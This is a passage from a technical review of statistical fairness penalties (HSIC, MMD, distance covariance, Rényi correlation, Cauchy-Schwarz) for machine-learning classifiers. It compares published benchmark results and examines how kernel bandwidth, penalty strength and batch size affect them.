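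Choosing the bandwidth from the data can limit the problem. Li and colleagues set the bandwidth of another kernel, the one on people's features, near the median distance between data points. For the probabilities in the running example, this rule gives σ = 0.3 and a squared MMD of 0.55. If the developer recomputes the bandwidth during training, squeezing the outputs closer together no longer lowers the penalty.

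The penalty that Liu and colleagues propose, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, uses the same three averages but takes logarithms:

log(within A) + log(within B) − 2 log(between A and B)

They argue that it is less sensitive than MMD to differences in scale between the groups' predictions. It still depends on the bandwidth, falling from 1.34 at σ = 0.25 to 0.0002 at σ = 2.5 in the running example.

### Does HSIC capture only linear dependence?

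Li and colleagues note that for a broad family of kernels, including the Gaussian, HSIC in the full population is zero if and only if the two variables are independent. The running example at σ = 0.25 has no linear dependence but a clearly positive HSIC. Baharlouei and colleagues are therefore wrong to state, in their paper on Rényi correlation, that HSIC captures only linear dependence, as ordinary correlation does. This claim was one of their reasons for proposing a different penalty. Later in the paper, they concede that "universal" kernels, which include the Gaussian, can solve the problem, though these may require a prohibitive amount of computation.

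Their criticism does fit the method they cite. Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Kernel Learning*, added HSIC to kernel ridge regression, which predicts a person's outcome from a weighted sum of their similarities to everyone in the training data. Without a fairness term, the weights solve one system of linear equations. With it they still do:

weights = (K + λI + (μ/n²) K L)⁻¹ y

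Here K holds the centred similarities between people's features, L holds those between their sensitive attributes, and y holds the outcomes. λ sets the strength of the usual complexity penalty, and μ sets the strength of the fairness penalty. Setting μ to zero gives ordinary kernel ridge regression.

The solution is this simple because the predictions enter HSIC through a linear kernel. Pérez-Suay and colleagues say that HSIC in their linear version is zero exactly when there is no "second-order dependence", meaning no covariance. Their kernel version applies a nonlinear kernel to the attribute, so the penalty can detect nonlinear patterns when the attribute is numeric, such as age, but it still leaves the predictions untransformed. With two groups, the penalty is the squared difference in average predictions times a constant, and the nonlinear kernel changes only the constant. Li and colleagues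 call equality of these averages fairness in expectation.

The objection about computation is also partly right. *Sensitivity Maps of the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2016) lists the size of the kernel matrices as one of the method's two main challenges, along with the difficulty of interpreting the result. A single matrix for all 45,000 people in Adult has two billion entries. A neural network trained in batches of 128 needs only about 16,000 entries per matrix at each step, which takes very little computation, but each step then estimates HSIC from only 128 people.

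Pérez-Suay and colleagues tested their method on two datasets. On Adult, they used either sex alone or sex and race together as the sensitive attributes. The kernel version kept classification error low while making its predictions almost independent of those attributes. The second dataset was a survey of 1,473 married women in Indonesia, used to predict contraceptive use. There, the method could reach any level of fairness with an increase of two to five percentage points in classification error. But both experiments measured fairness with HSIC itself, so we cannot tell from the results how much acceptance rates differed between groups.

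### Normalised HSIC

HSIC also depends on units. *A statistical approach to detect sensitive features in a group fairness setting* (2023) warns that it needs an appropriate normalisation before it can be used to compare degrees of dependence. Li and colleagues describe a more serious consequence for training. If the bandwidth of the attribute's kernel is free to vary, the optimiser can lower the penalty by changing it, while the predictions stay as unfair as before. Pérez-Suay and colleagues avoided this by choosing the bandwidth that maximised the measured dependence.

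Li and colleagues solve this by dividing out the variation in the transformed attribute. Their normalised penalty equals the most variance in the predictions that any function of the attribute can explain. With a Gaussian kernel on the attribute, this amount does not depend on the bandwidth, at least in the full population. On an artificial dataset with 700 training points, the normalised penalty gave a better trade-off between prediction error and dependence than the original, averaged over 50 trials, whether dependence was measured by HSIC or mutual information.

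This is the variance that Petrulionyte and colleagues penalise directly. For two groups it works out to

p(1 − p) × (difference in average predictions)²

so normalising removes the dependence on the attribute's kernel but still compares only averages.

On Communities and Crime, with race and income by race as the sensitive variables, a version of the unnormalised method cut the unfairness measure from 0.050 to 0.0024. The prediction error rose from 0.63 to 0.77, where always predicting the average would give about 1.

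### Penalising features instead of outputs

A neural network turns its input into successive lists of numbers, called features, and computes the score from the last list. HSIC works on lists as easily as on single numbers, so a developer can penalise dependence between the features and the sensitive attribute. This is useful because if the features are fully independent of the sensitive attribute, every decision computed from them is also independent of it, whatever the classifier and threshold.

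Pérez-Suay and colleagues had a linear precursor, which looks for combinations of the input features that keep as much dependence as possible on the original data and as little as possible on the attribute. The best-known version for deep networks comes from Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas (2018), in *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain*. They train a network to change each input slightly, for example by editing a photograph, so that

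- the changed input still predicts the true label;
- it stays close to the original;
- its features have a low HSIC with the sensitive attribute;
- the difference between the original's features and the new ones has a high HSIC with the attribute, so that the group information ends up in the part that the network removes.

For images, the features come from a separate network pretrained on other data. The HSIC terms use only people with positive labels, because the goal is equal opportunity. Quadrianto and colleagues write that any classifier trained on the changed data "will inherently satisfy the fairness criterion". They then trained ordinary classifiers on it. The table shows accuracy and the equal opportunity gap in percentage points, before and after the data was changed.

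| Data and task | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | 85.1 → 84.2 | 9.2 → 5.6 |
| CelebA photographs, attractiveness | 80.6 → 80.2 | 33.8 → 18.7 |
| CelebA written attributes, attractiveness | 79.1 → 75.9 | 39.9 → 12.4 |
| Diversity in Faces, age group | 52.9 → 60.3 | 27.2 → 9.9 |

The gaps shrink a lot with little loss of accuracy, but none disappears. On Adult, a constraint by Zafar and colleagues that acts on the classifier itself reached a gap of 1.8 with 85.0% accuracy, although its solver failed in four out of ten runs.

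The kernel may be part of the reason. Quadrianto and colleagues scale each image's features to length 1, and all the features are zero or positive, so the squared distance between two images is at most 2. With their kernel, exp(−distance²), no two images can have a similarity below about 0.14. The kernel is therefore fairly wide, so the penalty probably responds mostly to differences in average features.

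Another reason is that the final classifier can magnify whatever dependence remains. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, give a bound that makes this visible. Their network learns to divide its last layer of features into a part it uses for prediction and a part it discards. A low HSIC is the goal for the first part and a high HSIC for the second. For a linear classifier on top they prove

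difference in mean scores ≤ c × B × √(K × d) × √HSIC

where B is the largest weight in the classifier, K the number of classes, d the number of features it uses, and c a constant that can reach √2 divided by the smallest group's share of the population. If the classifier's weights are ten times larger, the same HSIC allows a difference ten times larger. In their test on COMPAS, where the smallest group had 5% of the people, c could be as high as 28.

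The bound limits the difference in mean scores, the quantity behind the covariance penalty. The HSIC in the bound uses linear kernels, while training uses Gaussian ones. Shkabrii and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that a nonlinear classifier could still recover the sensitive attribute from features that were supposed to be free of it.

Their results on CelebA let us directly compare the two places to put the penalty. The task is again to predict attractiveness, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Average precision measures how well the model ranks people.

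| Method | Average precision | Demographic parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.5 | 52.8 |
| HSIC on the predictions | 81.3 | 23.9 |
| HSIC on all the features | 80.7 | 26.6 |
| FairSplit | 80.4 | 18.3 |

Penalising all the features did slightly worse than penalising the predictions on both measures. Discarding some of the features helped more. On Adult, FairSplit's gap is only 1.0 point at the usual threshold but 19.8 points at the worst one. If the features were independent of gender, the gap would be zero at both thresholds. Shkabrii and colleagues note that the predicted scores on Adult cluster in a narrow range below 0.5. This suggests that the model accepts hardly anyone at the usual threshold, so the small gap there is little evidence of fairness.

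They also report that their results are stable across kernel types and bandwidths. This seems to contradict the running example, where changing the bandwidth changes the penalty by a factor of two thousand. A possible explanation is that the groups in CelebA differ mainly in their average features, which a kernel of any width detects, whereas the groups in the example were built to have equal averages.

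Requiring full independence of the features can also be too strict. Li and colleagues constructed a dataset in which the true outcome is independent of the sensitive attribute but the recorded outcome is biased by it. They compared four approaches using Gaussian process regression, a probabilistic form of kernel regression. The first two columns give the share of variance explained.

| Approach | Recorded outcome | True outcome | Correlation of predictions with the attribute |
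|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Leave out the attribute | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Make the inputs independent of the attribute | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Penalise HSIC on the predictions | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

Cleaning the inputs removed all the useful information along with the bias. The penalty on predictions removed the correlation and brought the model closer to the truth, because a prediction can combine two features that each depend on the attribute into something that doesn't. The dataset was designed to show this, and real data will rarely be so extreme. A penalty on a network's features falls between these two approaches, since the network learns those features for the prediction task. It also applies to fewer models. Jung and colleagues class the method of Quadrianto and colleagues among those that work only with deep networks.

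### Distance covariance

Distance covariance is a relative of HSIC that has no bandwidth. It replaces the table of similarities between outputs with a table of distances |u − v|, does the same for the attribute, centres both tables, and averages the products over all pairs. The link to HSIC is the kernel

k(u, v) = ½(|u| + |v| − |u − v|)

Centring removes every term that depends on only one of the two values, which reduces this kernel to −½ times the centred distance. The squared distance covariance is therefore four times the HSIC with this kernel used for both variables. Like HSIC with a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only when the variables are independent, provided they have finite means.

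For two groups coded 0 and 1, it has an unusually direct meaning:

squared distance covariance = 4p²(1 − p)² × ∫ (parity gap at threshold t)² dt

In the running example, any threshold between 0.10 and 0.40 accepts all of A and 40% of B, a gap of 0.6, and any threshold between 0.40 and 0.85 gives a gap of 0.4. The integral of the squared gap is 0.36 × 0.30 + 0.16 × 0.45 = 0.18, so the squared distance covariance is 0.045, out of a maximum of 0.25 for equal-sized groups. Squeezing the probabilities tenfold towards 0.5 reduces it tenfold, to 0.0045, whereas the Gaussian kernel's value falls by a factor of more than 2,000. The squared distance covariance can still be small despite a gap at the one threshold the bank uses, if that gap exists only over a narrow range of thresholds.

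*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) uses distance covariance as a penalty when there are several sensitive attributes of different kinds, such as sex, ethnicity and age. The paper addresses "fairness gerrymandering", where a model is fair on each attribute separately but not on their combinations. For example, a classifier that accepts only women under 40 and men over 40 can have the same acceptance rate for both sexes and for both age bands, even though it accepts everyone in two of the four subgroups and no one in the other two.

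Lee and colleagues propose two penalties. Joint distance covariance measures the dependence among the output and all the attributes together. It is zero only if the output and the attributes are all mutually independent, so if ethnicity and age are related in the population, no model can bring it to zero. Concatenated distance covariance, which they invented, combines the attributes into a single list and computes the ordinary distance covariance between that list and the output. They report that it reduces unfairness about as well as the joint penalty, and sometimes better.

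The concatenated version detects the gerrymandered classifier, but only weakly. With four subgroups of equal size and both attributes coded 0 and 1, its squared value is 0.073. A classifier that accepts all women and no men would get 0.177, though its largest gap between subgroups is also 100 points. Two people who differ in both attributes are only √2 apart, not 2, and because they get the same decision here, such pairs offset part of the measured dependence. A model could therefore incur a smaller penalty by keeping a gap between combinations than by keeping a gap between the sexes.

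On COMPAS, Lee and colleagues first applied their penalty to ethnicity with two categories, Caucasian and everyone else, as many earlier methods do. This narrowed the gap in average predicted reoffending between the two groups but left gaps between men and women, and among the ethnic groups merged into the second category. When they applied the penalty to all attributes, average predicted rates were similar across every group and every combination of sex and ethnicity. Like the results of Buyl and colleagues, these are averages of predictions, not rates of hard decisions.

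Lee and colleagues also claim that their penalties are faster than kernel methods, since the penalties need a number of operations proportional to n² and an earlier kernel method for several attributes needs n³. That comparison holds for kernel methods that have to invert a matrix, but plain HSIC also needs only n².

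## How do the penalties compare when tested side by side?

No penalty performs best in every test. Covariance, the crudest of the three, did worse than Rényi correlation in the paper that introduced the Rényi penalty, roughly as well in a later test on tables of personal records, and clearly better on photographs. Many of the published differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The broadest comparison uses a different model for each kind of data, so it can't show how much of a result is due to the model.

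### Logistic regression on three datasets

Baharlouei and colleagues added each penalty separately to logistic regression, using Pearson correlation for the covariance penalty. They trained on Adult, Bank Marketing and German Credit and plotted accuracy against fairness as they strengthened the penalty. With two groups, they measured fairness by the ratio of acceptance rates, as in the 80% rule. When they combined gender with marital status on German Credit and with race on Adult, they used one divided by the largest gap in acceptance rates between any two groups.

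The Rényi penalty reduced accuracy the least, especially at high levels of fairness. On Adult and Bank Marketing, the correlation and HSIC penalties usually could not raise the fairness ratio past a certain limit. With combined attributes, they also reached a point where raising λ did not improve fairness.

All the penalties in this test use the same model, so the differences must come from the penalties or their tuning. But the discussion of the curves does not include the spread between runs, and the reciprocal scale magnifies differences between models that are already nearly fair. Cutting the gap from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the score from 10 to 20, while cutting it from 0.02 to 0.01 raises it from 50 to 100.

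The limit is not fixed for covariance either. The linear model of Lohaus and colleagues closed the gap on Adult completely, but only by giving almost everyone the same prediction.

### Five datasets and three models

Jung and colleagues ran a broader comparison, measuring fairness with DCA. They used logistic regression for Adult and COMPAS, ResNet18 (an 18-layer image network) for UTKFace and CelebA, and BERT (a pretrained language model) for CivilComments. They searched a grid of penalty strengths for each method and averaged the results over four random seeds. For each method, they reported the setting with the lowest DCA among those that kept at least 95% of the unpenalised model's accuracy.

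CelebA is the only dataset with results for all three penalties. The covariance penalty needs a yes-or-no task, which rules out UTKFace with its three age bands. Jung and colleagues used the Rényi penalty only with two groups, because the version for more groups gives biased estimates in small batches. Their HSIC penalty acts on a deep network's features, so it doesn't apply to logistic regression, and on CivilComments its gradients exploded and training did not converge.

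Each cell gives balanced accuracy, then DCA with its standard deviation across seeds, all in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | No penalty | Covariance | Rényi | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 81.95; 6.83 ± 0.06 | 78.68; 5.08 ± 0.51 | 77.09; 4.86 ± 0.78 | – |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 63.29; 14.51 ± 0.00 | 60.31; 7.58 ± 3.71 | 61.44; 6.77 ± 0.86 | – |
| UTKFace, ResNet18 | 78.83; 19.42 ± 1.44 | – | – | 77.35; 17.58 ± 1.67 |
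| CelebA, ResNet18 | 85.80; 14.24 ± 0.84 | 90.10; 7.57 ± 0.84 | 86.22; 10.62 ± 1.10 | 86.63; 9.10 ± 3.19 |
| CivilComments, BERT | 78.12; 12.24 ± 2.37 | 76.39; 12.18 ± 4.07 | – | did not converge |

Rényi correlation has the lowest DCA on Adult and COMPAS, and covariance has the lowest on CelebA. (The reweighting method that Jung and colleagues propose beat all three penalties on every dataset.)

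One entry breaks the selection rule. On Adult, 95% of the baseline accuracy is 77.85, but the Rényi model's accuracy is 77.09. The shortfall of 0.76 is more than three times the standard deviation of that accuracy, so rounding can't explain it, and Jung and colleagues don't comment on it. If they had applied the rule, they would have reported a different penalty strength, probably with a higher DCA, and Rényi's lead over covariance on Adult, which is only 0.22, might well have disappeared.

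The rule also favours methods with erratic results, because they are more likely to produce one very low DCA among their settings. Jung and colleagues describe separate test sets but no validation set for choosing the setting. If they chose it using the test results, the reported values are somewhat too low, especially for the noisiest methods.

### Which differences exceed the spread?

The average of four runs is uncertain by about half the standard deviation of a single run. For the difference between two such averages, the uncertainty is

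½ × √(sd₁² + sd₂²)

With only four runs, a difference should be roughly three times this large before we rule out chance. The table shows the results of this test for every pair of penalties that Jung and colleagues ran on the same dataset.

| Comparison | Lower DCA | Difference | Uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, covariance and Rényi | Rényi | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| COMPAS, covariance and Rényi | Rényi | 0.81 | 1.90 | 0.4 |
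| CelebA, covariance and Rényi | covariance | 3.05 | 0.69 | 4.4 |
| CelebA, covariance and HSIC | covariance | 1.53 | 1.65 | 0.9 |
| CelebA, Rényi and HSIC | HSIC | 1.52 | 1.69 | 0.9 |

Only covariance's lead over Rényi on CelebA can be distinguished from a tie. The order reverses on the tabular data, but these results don't establish Rényi's lead there.

The penalties do better when compared with using no penalty. On Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, covariance and Rényi each cut DCA by at least 3.7 times the uncertainty. HSIC narrowly passes on CelebA, where it cut DCA by 3.1 times the uncertainty, and fails on UTKFace, where the figure was 1.7. On CivilComments, covariance lowered the average DCA by 0.06, a negligible amount.

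These standard deviations cover only part of the uncertainty. The unpenalised model on COMPAS has a standard deviation of 0.00, which suggests that the seeds changed the starting weights and batch order but not the train-test split. The smallest combination of group and label in COMPAS has only 822 people. If a fifth of them are in the test set, the accuracy for that combination is uncertain by about four percentage points. All the methods are evaluated on the same test set, so some of this error cancels when we compare them, but each method's DCA value could be several points off.

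Covariance lowered DCA on CelebA and raised balanced accuracy from 85.80 to 90.10, but this result calls for further caution. The dataset has 1,567 blond men and 23,060 blond women, and balanced accuracy gives both groups the same weight, so a model that gets better at recognising blond men improves on both measures. On Adult and COMPAS, each penalty that reduced DCA also reduced accuracy.

### The model changes with the dataset

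Jung and colleagues write that surrogate penalties are "sensitive to choices of model architectures and task settings". Their experiments can't test the claim about architecture, because they use only one model per dataset. Between Adult and CelebA, the model changes from logistic regression to a deep network, but the input also changes from a few personal details to a photograph. The rare combination of group and label and the relation between accuracy and DCA change too. Any of these differences could explain why covariance did better.

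The covariance and Rényi penalties are indistinguishable on both logistic regression datasets. With ResNet18, the HSIC penalty cut DCA by 5.14 on CelebA and by 1.84 on UTKFace, although the noise is too large to be sure that the two reductions differ. If they do, the cause is the task, since the network is the same.

Isolating the effect of architecture would require training several models on one dataset, with the same penalty and an equally thorough search for λ for each model. CelebA would suit this well, because a logistic regression on frozen ResNet18 features could be compared with a ResNet18 trained end to end, using the same photographs, labels and groups.

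Implementation details can matter as much as the choice of measure. Jung and colleagues also tested MFD, an earlier method that applies MMD to a network's features while training the network to imitate a previously trained "teacher". On CelebA, MFD reached a DCA of 4.44 at 90.97% accuracy, against 9.10 at 86.63% for HSIC, although MMD and HSIC are closely related. The teacher probably accounts for much of the difference. The comparison also used only part of Quadrianto and colleagues' original HSIC method, the term that removes group information from the features.

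### The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty

The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, from the December 2025 preprint by Liu and colleagues, estimates a divergence between two distributions. Let a(z) and b(z) be the densities of the predicted probabilities in groups A and B. The divergence is

−log [ (∫ a(z) b(z) dz)² / (∫ a(z)² dz × ∫ b(z)² dz) ]

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the fraction is never more than 1. It equals 1, making the divergence zero, only when the two densities are the same. Estimating the densities with a Gaussian kernel gives the formula from the previous section, with its three averages of similarities.

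A kernel represents each group as a vector that holds the group's average for each of the kernel's transformations. MMD is the distance between the two vectors, while the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence depends only on the angle between them and equals −2 log(cosine of the angle). In the running example with σ = 0.25, the vectors have lengths 1 and 0.72, and the angle between them is about 59 degrees, with a cosine of 0.51. This gives the divergence of 1.34 from the previous section.

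*Fairness via Independence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the preprint, attributes the penalty's claimed insensitivity to scale to the fact that it ignores the lengths of the two vectors. Any advantage from this can only be a matter of degree, because with a Gaussian kernel the vectors point in exactly the same direction only if the distributions are identical.

Their main theoretical argument is that, for normal distributions, the divergence never exceeds the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They call this a tighter bound and expect it to give better fairness, but being smaller is a disadvantage for a penalty. By Pinsker's inequality, the parity gap at any threshold is at most √(KL/2), so a small KL divergence guarantees a small gap. That guarantee does not carry over to a smaller quantity.

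For example, suppose the predicted probabilities in A are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.50. Half of B is spread evenly over the same range and the other half between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.5 accepts nobody in A and 25% of B. The KL divergence from A to B is 0.68, but the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is only 0.01, because squaring the densities gives most of the weight to the narrow peak that both groups share.

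Liu and colleagues also plot each penalty around a trained model. The innermost contour runs from −2 to 1 for their penalty and from −2 to 2 for HSIC and KL. They take the smaller region as evidence that their penalty is more robust, though a smaller region would ordinarily mean that the penalty rises faster when the parameters change.

### Cauchy-Schwarz against HSIC

The experiments are stronger than the theory. Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network on four tabular datasets and a ResNet18 on CelebA, using ten random splits for each dataset. Two of the tabular datasets, ACS-I and ACS-T, come from the American Community Survey and concern income and travel time, while the CelebA task is to predict attractiveness. The table gives accuracy, then the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity (EO) gap in percentage points, each for HSIC then Cauchy-Schwarz (CS).

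| Data and sensitive attribute | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, HSIC / CS | Parity gap, HSIC / CS | EO gap, HSIC / CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 85.6 | 82.9 / 83.3 | 2.66 / 2.42 | 18.47 / 2.27 |
| Adult, race | 84.4 | 85.0 / 83.5 | 7.90 / 2.16 | 2.11 / 0.44 |
| COMPAS, gender | 66.9 | 63.2 / 64.3 | 1.84 / 1.30 | 2.60 / 0.44 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.0 | 64.5 / 65.6 | 2.21 / 1.79 | 2.72 / 1.48 |
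| ACS-I, gender | 82.0 | 81.4 / 81.9 | 1.54 / 0.77 | 4.95 / 0.90 |
| ACS-I, race | 81.2 | 81.4 / 80.8 | 1.04 / 0.81 | 2.77 / 1.35 |
| ACS-T, gender | 66.2 | 66.0 / 65.7 | 0.98 / 0.17 | 1.00 / 0.75 |
| ACS-T, race | 66.4 | 65.8 / 65.2 | 1.75 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 1.38 |
| CelebA, gender | 78.1 | 63.4 / 65.1 | 2.24 / 0.98 | 3.83 / 1.53 |
| CelebA, young or not | 78.1 | 66.0 / 65.3 | 1.99 / 1.28 | 1.04 / 0.30 |

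The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty has a lower parity gap than HSIC in all ten rows. Seven of these differences exceed the spread under the same kind of test as before, with a ratio of about 2 because there are ten runs. The exceptions are Adult with gender, COMPAS with race and ACS-I with race. On equal opportunity, the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is better in nine rows, clearly in seven and borderline in two, while HSIC is clearly better on ACS-T with race.

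Some of these leads may reflect only how strong each penalty was. Liu and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation but don't say how they weighed accuracy against fairness. On Adult with race, the HSIC model is more accurate than the unpenalised one and has a parity gap of 7.90, so its penalty was probably weak. On CelebA, always guessing the more common label would be about 51% accurate, and all the penalised models fell from 78% accuracy to between 62% and 67%. For the same task, Shkabrii and colleagues' HSIC penalty on the predictions left a much larger gap between men and women but hurt the model's ranking of people far less.

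Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the methods at equal accuracy, using trade-off curves on three datasets. On Adult, the parity gap rises abruptly once accuracy passes about 82% for methods such as the mutual information penalty, and 85% for Cauchy-Schwarz. The corresponding figures are 63% and 65.5% on COMPAS, and 81% and 81.5% on ACS-I.

The advantage is smaller on other measures. On four more fairness metrics, tested on Adult with gender, Cauchy-Schwarz had the best average on two, and neither lead over the runner-up exceeds the spread. One of the four is the difference in average predicted probability between men and women who earn more than $50,000. With the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, this difference was 15.25 points, even though the equal opportunity gap was only 2.27.

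Another test split Adult into four groups by sex and race and used the same penalty strength of 0.5 for every method. The largest parity gap between groups was 24.1 points with Cauchy-Schwarz and 26.2 with HSIC. Both gaps are large, and neither result has a reported spread. Using the same strength for every method also makes the comparison poor, because the main experiments searched HSIC strengths up to 1,000.

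### Problems with the bandwidth

Liu and colleagues describe the bandwidth of their kernel in two incompatible ways. In the main text they set it by the median heuristic, from the distances between data points, and in an appendix they say the main experiments used a moderate value such as 10. The appendix also tests several bandwidths on Adult with gender:

| Bandwidth | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
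|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8 | 3.39 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 76.9 | 12.80 | 7.76 |
| 10 | 85.5 | 20.27 | 5.64 |
| 20 | 85.0 | 19.40 | 8.08 |

They conclude that results are stable over a reasonable range of bandwidths. But at a bandwidth of 10, the gap is larger than the unpenalised network's 16.52 in the main results. With such a wide kernel, every pair of people has a similarity above 0.99 and the divergence is close to zero whatever the model does, so the wide settings look stable because the penalty has almost no effect.

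At a bandwidth of 1, the accuracy of 24.8% matches the share of people in Adult with a positive label, so the model probably accepts nearly everyone. But a separate comparison of kernels lists 84.7% accuracy for a Gaussian kernel with the same bandwidth. The main results for Adult must come from some other setting, and the description doesn't make clear which.

### Rényi correlation on Adult

On the Adult dataset, with gender as the sensitive attribute, Liu and colleagues also tested penalties on distance covariance and on Rényi correlation estimated with neural networks. The table adds their results for HSIC, Cauchy-Schwarz and mutual information.

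| Penalty | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.63 ± 0.34 | 16.52 ± 0.91 | 8.43 ± 3.20 |
| Rényi correlation | 80.13 ± 1.35 | 3.82 ± 0.84 | 6.82 ± 3.77 |
| HSIC | 82.89 ± 0.23 | 2.66 ± 0.54 | 18.47 ± 1.22 |
| Distance covariance | 82.31 ± 0.62 | 4.75 ± 1.67 | 12.41 ± 1.44 |
| Mutual information | 81.81 ± 0.52 | 0.71 ± 0.40 | 12.45 ± 2.38 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.31 ± 0.47 | 2.42 ± 0.85 | 2.27 ± 1.04 |

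HSIC did better than Rényi correlation on accuracy and parity but worse on equal opportunity, and each difference was larger than the spread. All these penalties target parity, and HSIC more than doubled the equal opportunity gap in achieving it. About 31% of the men in Adult and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000, so a model can equalise acceptance rates by accepting fewer of the high-earning men or more of the high-earning women. Cauchy-Schwarz kept both gaps small, but this requires accepting a larger share of low-earning women than of low-earning men, an error that neither gap measures.

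Accuracy varies most with the Rényi penalty. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the neural estimator, which makes training noisy and sensitive to its settings. They say they tuned this penalty by the same procedure as the others but list no search range for it.

In logistic regression tests on Adult by Baharlouei and colleagues, Rényi correlation beat HSIC on parity. The later study reversed that order on the same dataset, so the data doesn't explain the difference. The model changed from logistic regression to a neural network, but the Rényi penalty also changed, from an exact formula to a neural estimate. The later study also used a Gaussian kernel for HSIC, while the earlier one describes a measure of linear dependence.

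## Why does the penalty strength have to be tuned each time?

The penalty strength λ sets how much extra prediction loss training will accept to reduce the fairness penalty by one unit. One unit of covariance represents quite a different amount of unfairness from one unit of HSIC. Even for a single measure, the amount of unfairness a unit represents changes with the scale of the model's scores, the group sizes and the training batch size. A λ that worked in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to the next, so developers usually train the model many times with different values and pick one of the results.

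### The same decisions can have very different penalties

Multiplying every score in the running example by ten changes no decisions, because no score crosses zero. The table shows the effect on the three measures, with Rényi correlation and HSIC (σ = 0.25) computed from the predicted probabilities.

| | Original scores | Scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Covariance | −0.055 | −0.55 |
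| Rényi correlation | 0 | 0.47 |
| HSIC | 0.098 | 0.040 |

Covariance grows tenfold because it is linear in the scores, so a developer would have to divide λ by ten to keep the penalty's weight the same. Rényi correlation rises because larger scores push the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which brings each group's average probability close to its acceptance rate. HSIC falls because A and the lower part of B now have almost the same probability.

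The prediction loss stops a model from rescaling its scores freely, but the scale still differs between models. A network that trains for longer, or with a weaker penalty on large weights, tends to produce larger scores on its training data, which increases the covariance.

Rényi correlation always lies between 0 and 1, which makes its λ somewhat easier to carry over. However, Baharlouei and colleagues penalise the squared correlation ρ², while Grari and colleagues penalise ρ itself. At a correlation of 0.2, the first penalty is 0.04 and the second is 0.2, so the same λ gives the first a fifth of the weight of the second. HSIC has no natural scale, since its value for the same predictions can vary by a factor of thousands depending on the kernel's bandwidth.

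### The ranges that researchers search

Jung and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both list the values of λ they tried.

| Study | Penalty | Smallest λ | Largest λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Covariance | 0.01 | 100 |
| Jung and colleagues | Rényi correlation | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Jung and colleagues | HSIC, MMD | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Difference in average probability | 0.5 | 4 |
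| Liu and colleagues | Mutual information | 0.05 | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | HSIC | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Cauchy-Schwarz | 0.000001 | 150 |

Part of the reason HSIC needs such large values is that it behaves like a squared difference. Let d be the difference that a penalty measures, and suppose that narrowing it by one unit costs g in prediction loss, at least near the solution. If the penalty is λ|d|, training closes the difference completely when λ exceeds g and leaves it alone when λ is smaller. If the penalty is λd², training stops narrowing the difference where 2λd = g, which leaves

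d = g / (2λ)

Doubling λ halves the remaining difference between groups but never removes it. With equal groups and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, HSIC is roughly d²/8, where d is the difference in average probability. When d has fallen to 0.02, HSIC needs a λ of 200 to have the same gradient with respect to d as an absolute difference penalty with a λ of 1. This fits the ranges that Liu and colleagues used, which went up to 4 for the absolute difference and up to 1,000 for HSIC.

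The spacing of the penalty strengths tried in a search matters as well as their range. On Adult, Liu and colleagues varied the strength of the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty together with the weight decay, a separate penalty on large model weights. Raising the fairness strength from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the parity gap from 6.7 to 2.8 percentage points, but at 0.1 fairness was markedly worse again. A search with one value per power of ten would have tried 0.01 and 0.1 and missed the better setting between them. Weight decay mattered much less, since a ten-thousandfold increase only moved the gap from 7.2 to 4.2 points.

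Even a published list of values can be hard to reuse. In the paper's training objective, α is the fairness strength and β is the weight decay, but the list of search values uses β for the fairness strengths. The list also leaves out MMD, one of the main baselines.

### Small batches inflate the penalty

A neural network usually trains on small batches, and each step estimates the penalty from one batch. Jung and colleagues used 128 examples per batch for tables and images and 24 for text. Liu and colleagues used 32 on COMPAS, 256 on CelebA, 1,024 on Adult and 4,096 on the two census datasets.

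A batch estimate of the difference between two averages is right on average, because errors in either direction cancel. Its square is too large on average, because squaring turns errors in both directions into positive numbers:

expected (estimated d)² = d² + (variance of the estimate)

The Rényi penalty for two groups contains such a square. In the running example its true value is zero, since both groups average 0.40. But the probabilities within B have a standard deviation of 0.37, so the estimate of ρ² averages about 0.002 in batches with 64 people from each group and about 0.012 in batches with 12 from each.

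The problem gets worse with more groups. Suppose a classifier is perfectly fair and certain about everyone, with all probabilities close to 0 or 1. With five groups and a batch of 24, the estimate of ρ² averages 4/23, or about 0.17, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.4. Jung and colleagues used five groups and batches of this size on CivilComments, so the Rényi penalty would have been large even for such a classifier.

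HSIC has a different source of bias. The usual formula averages over all pairs of people in the batch, including each person paired with themselves, and that pair always has a similarity of 1. For two groups this adds to the squared MMD, on average,

(1 − average similarity within A) / n_A + (1 − average similarity within B) / n_B

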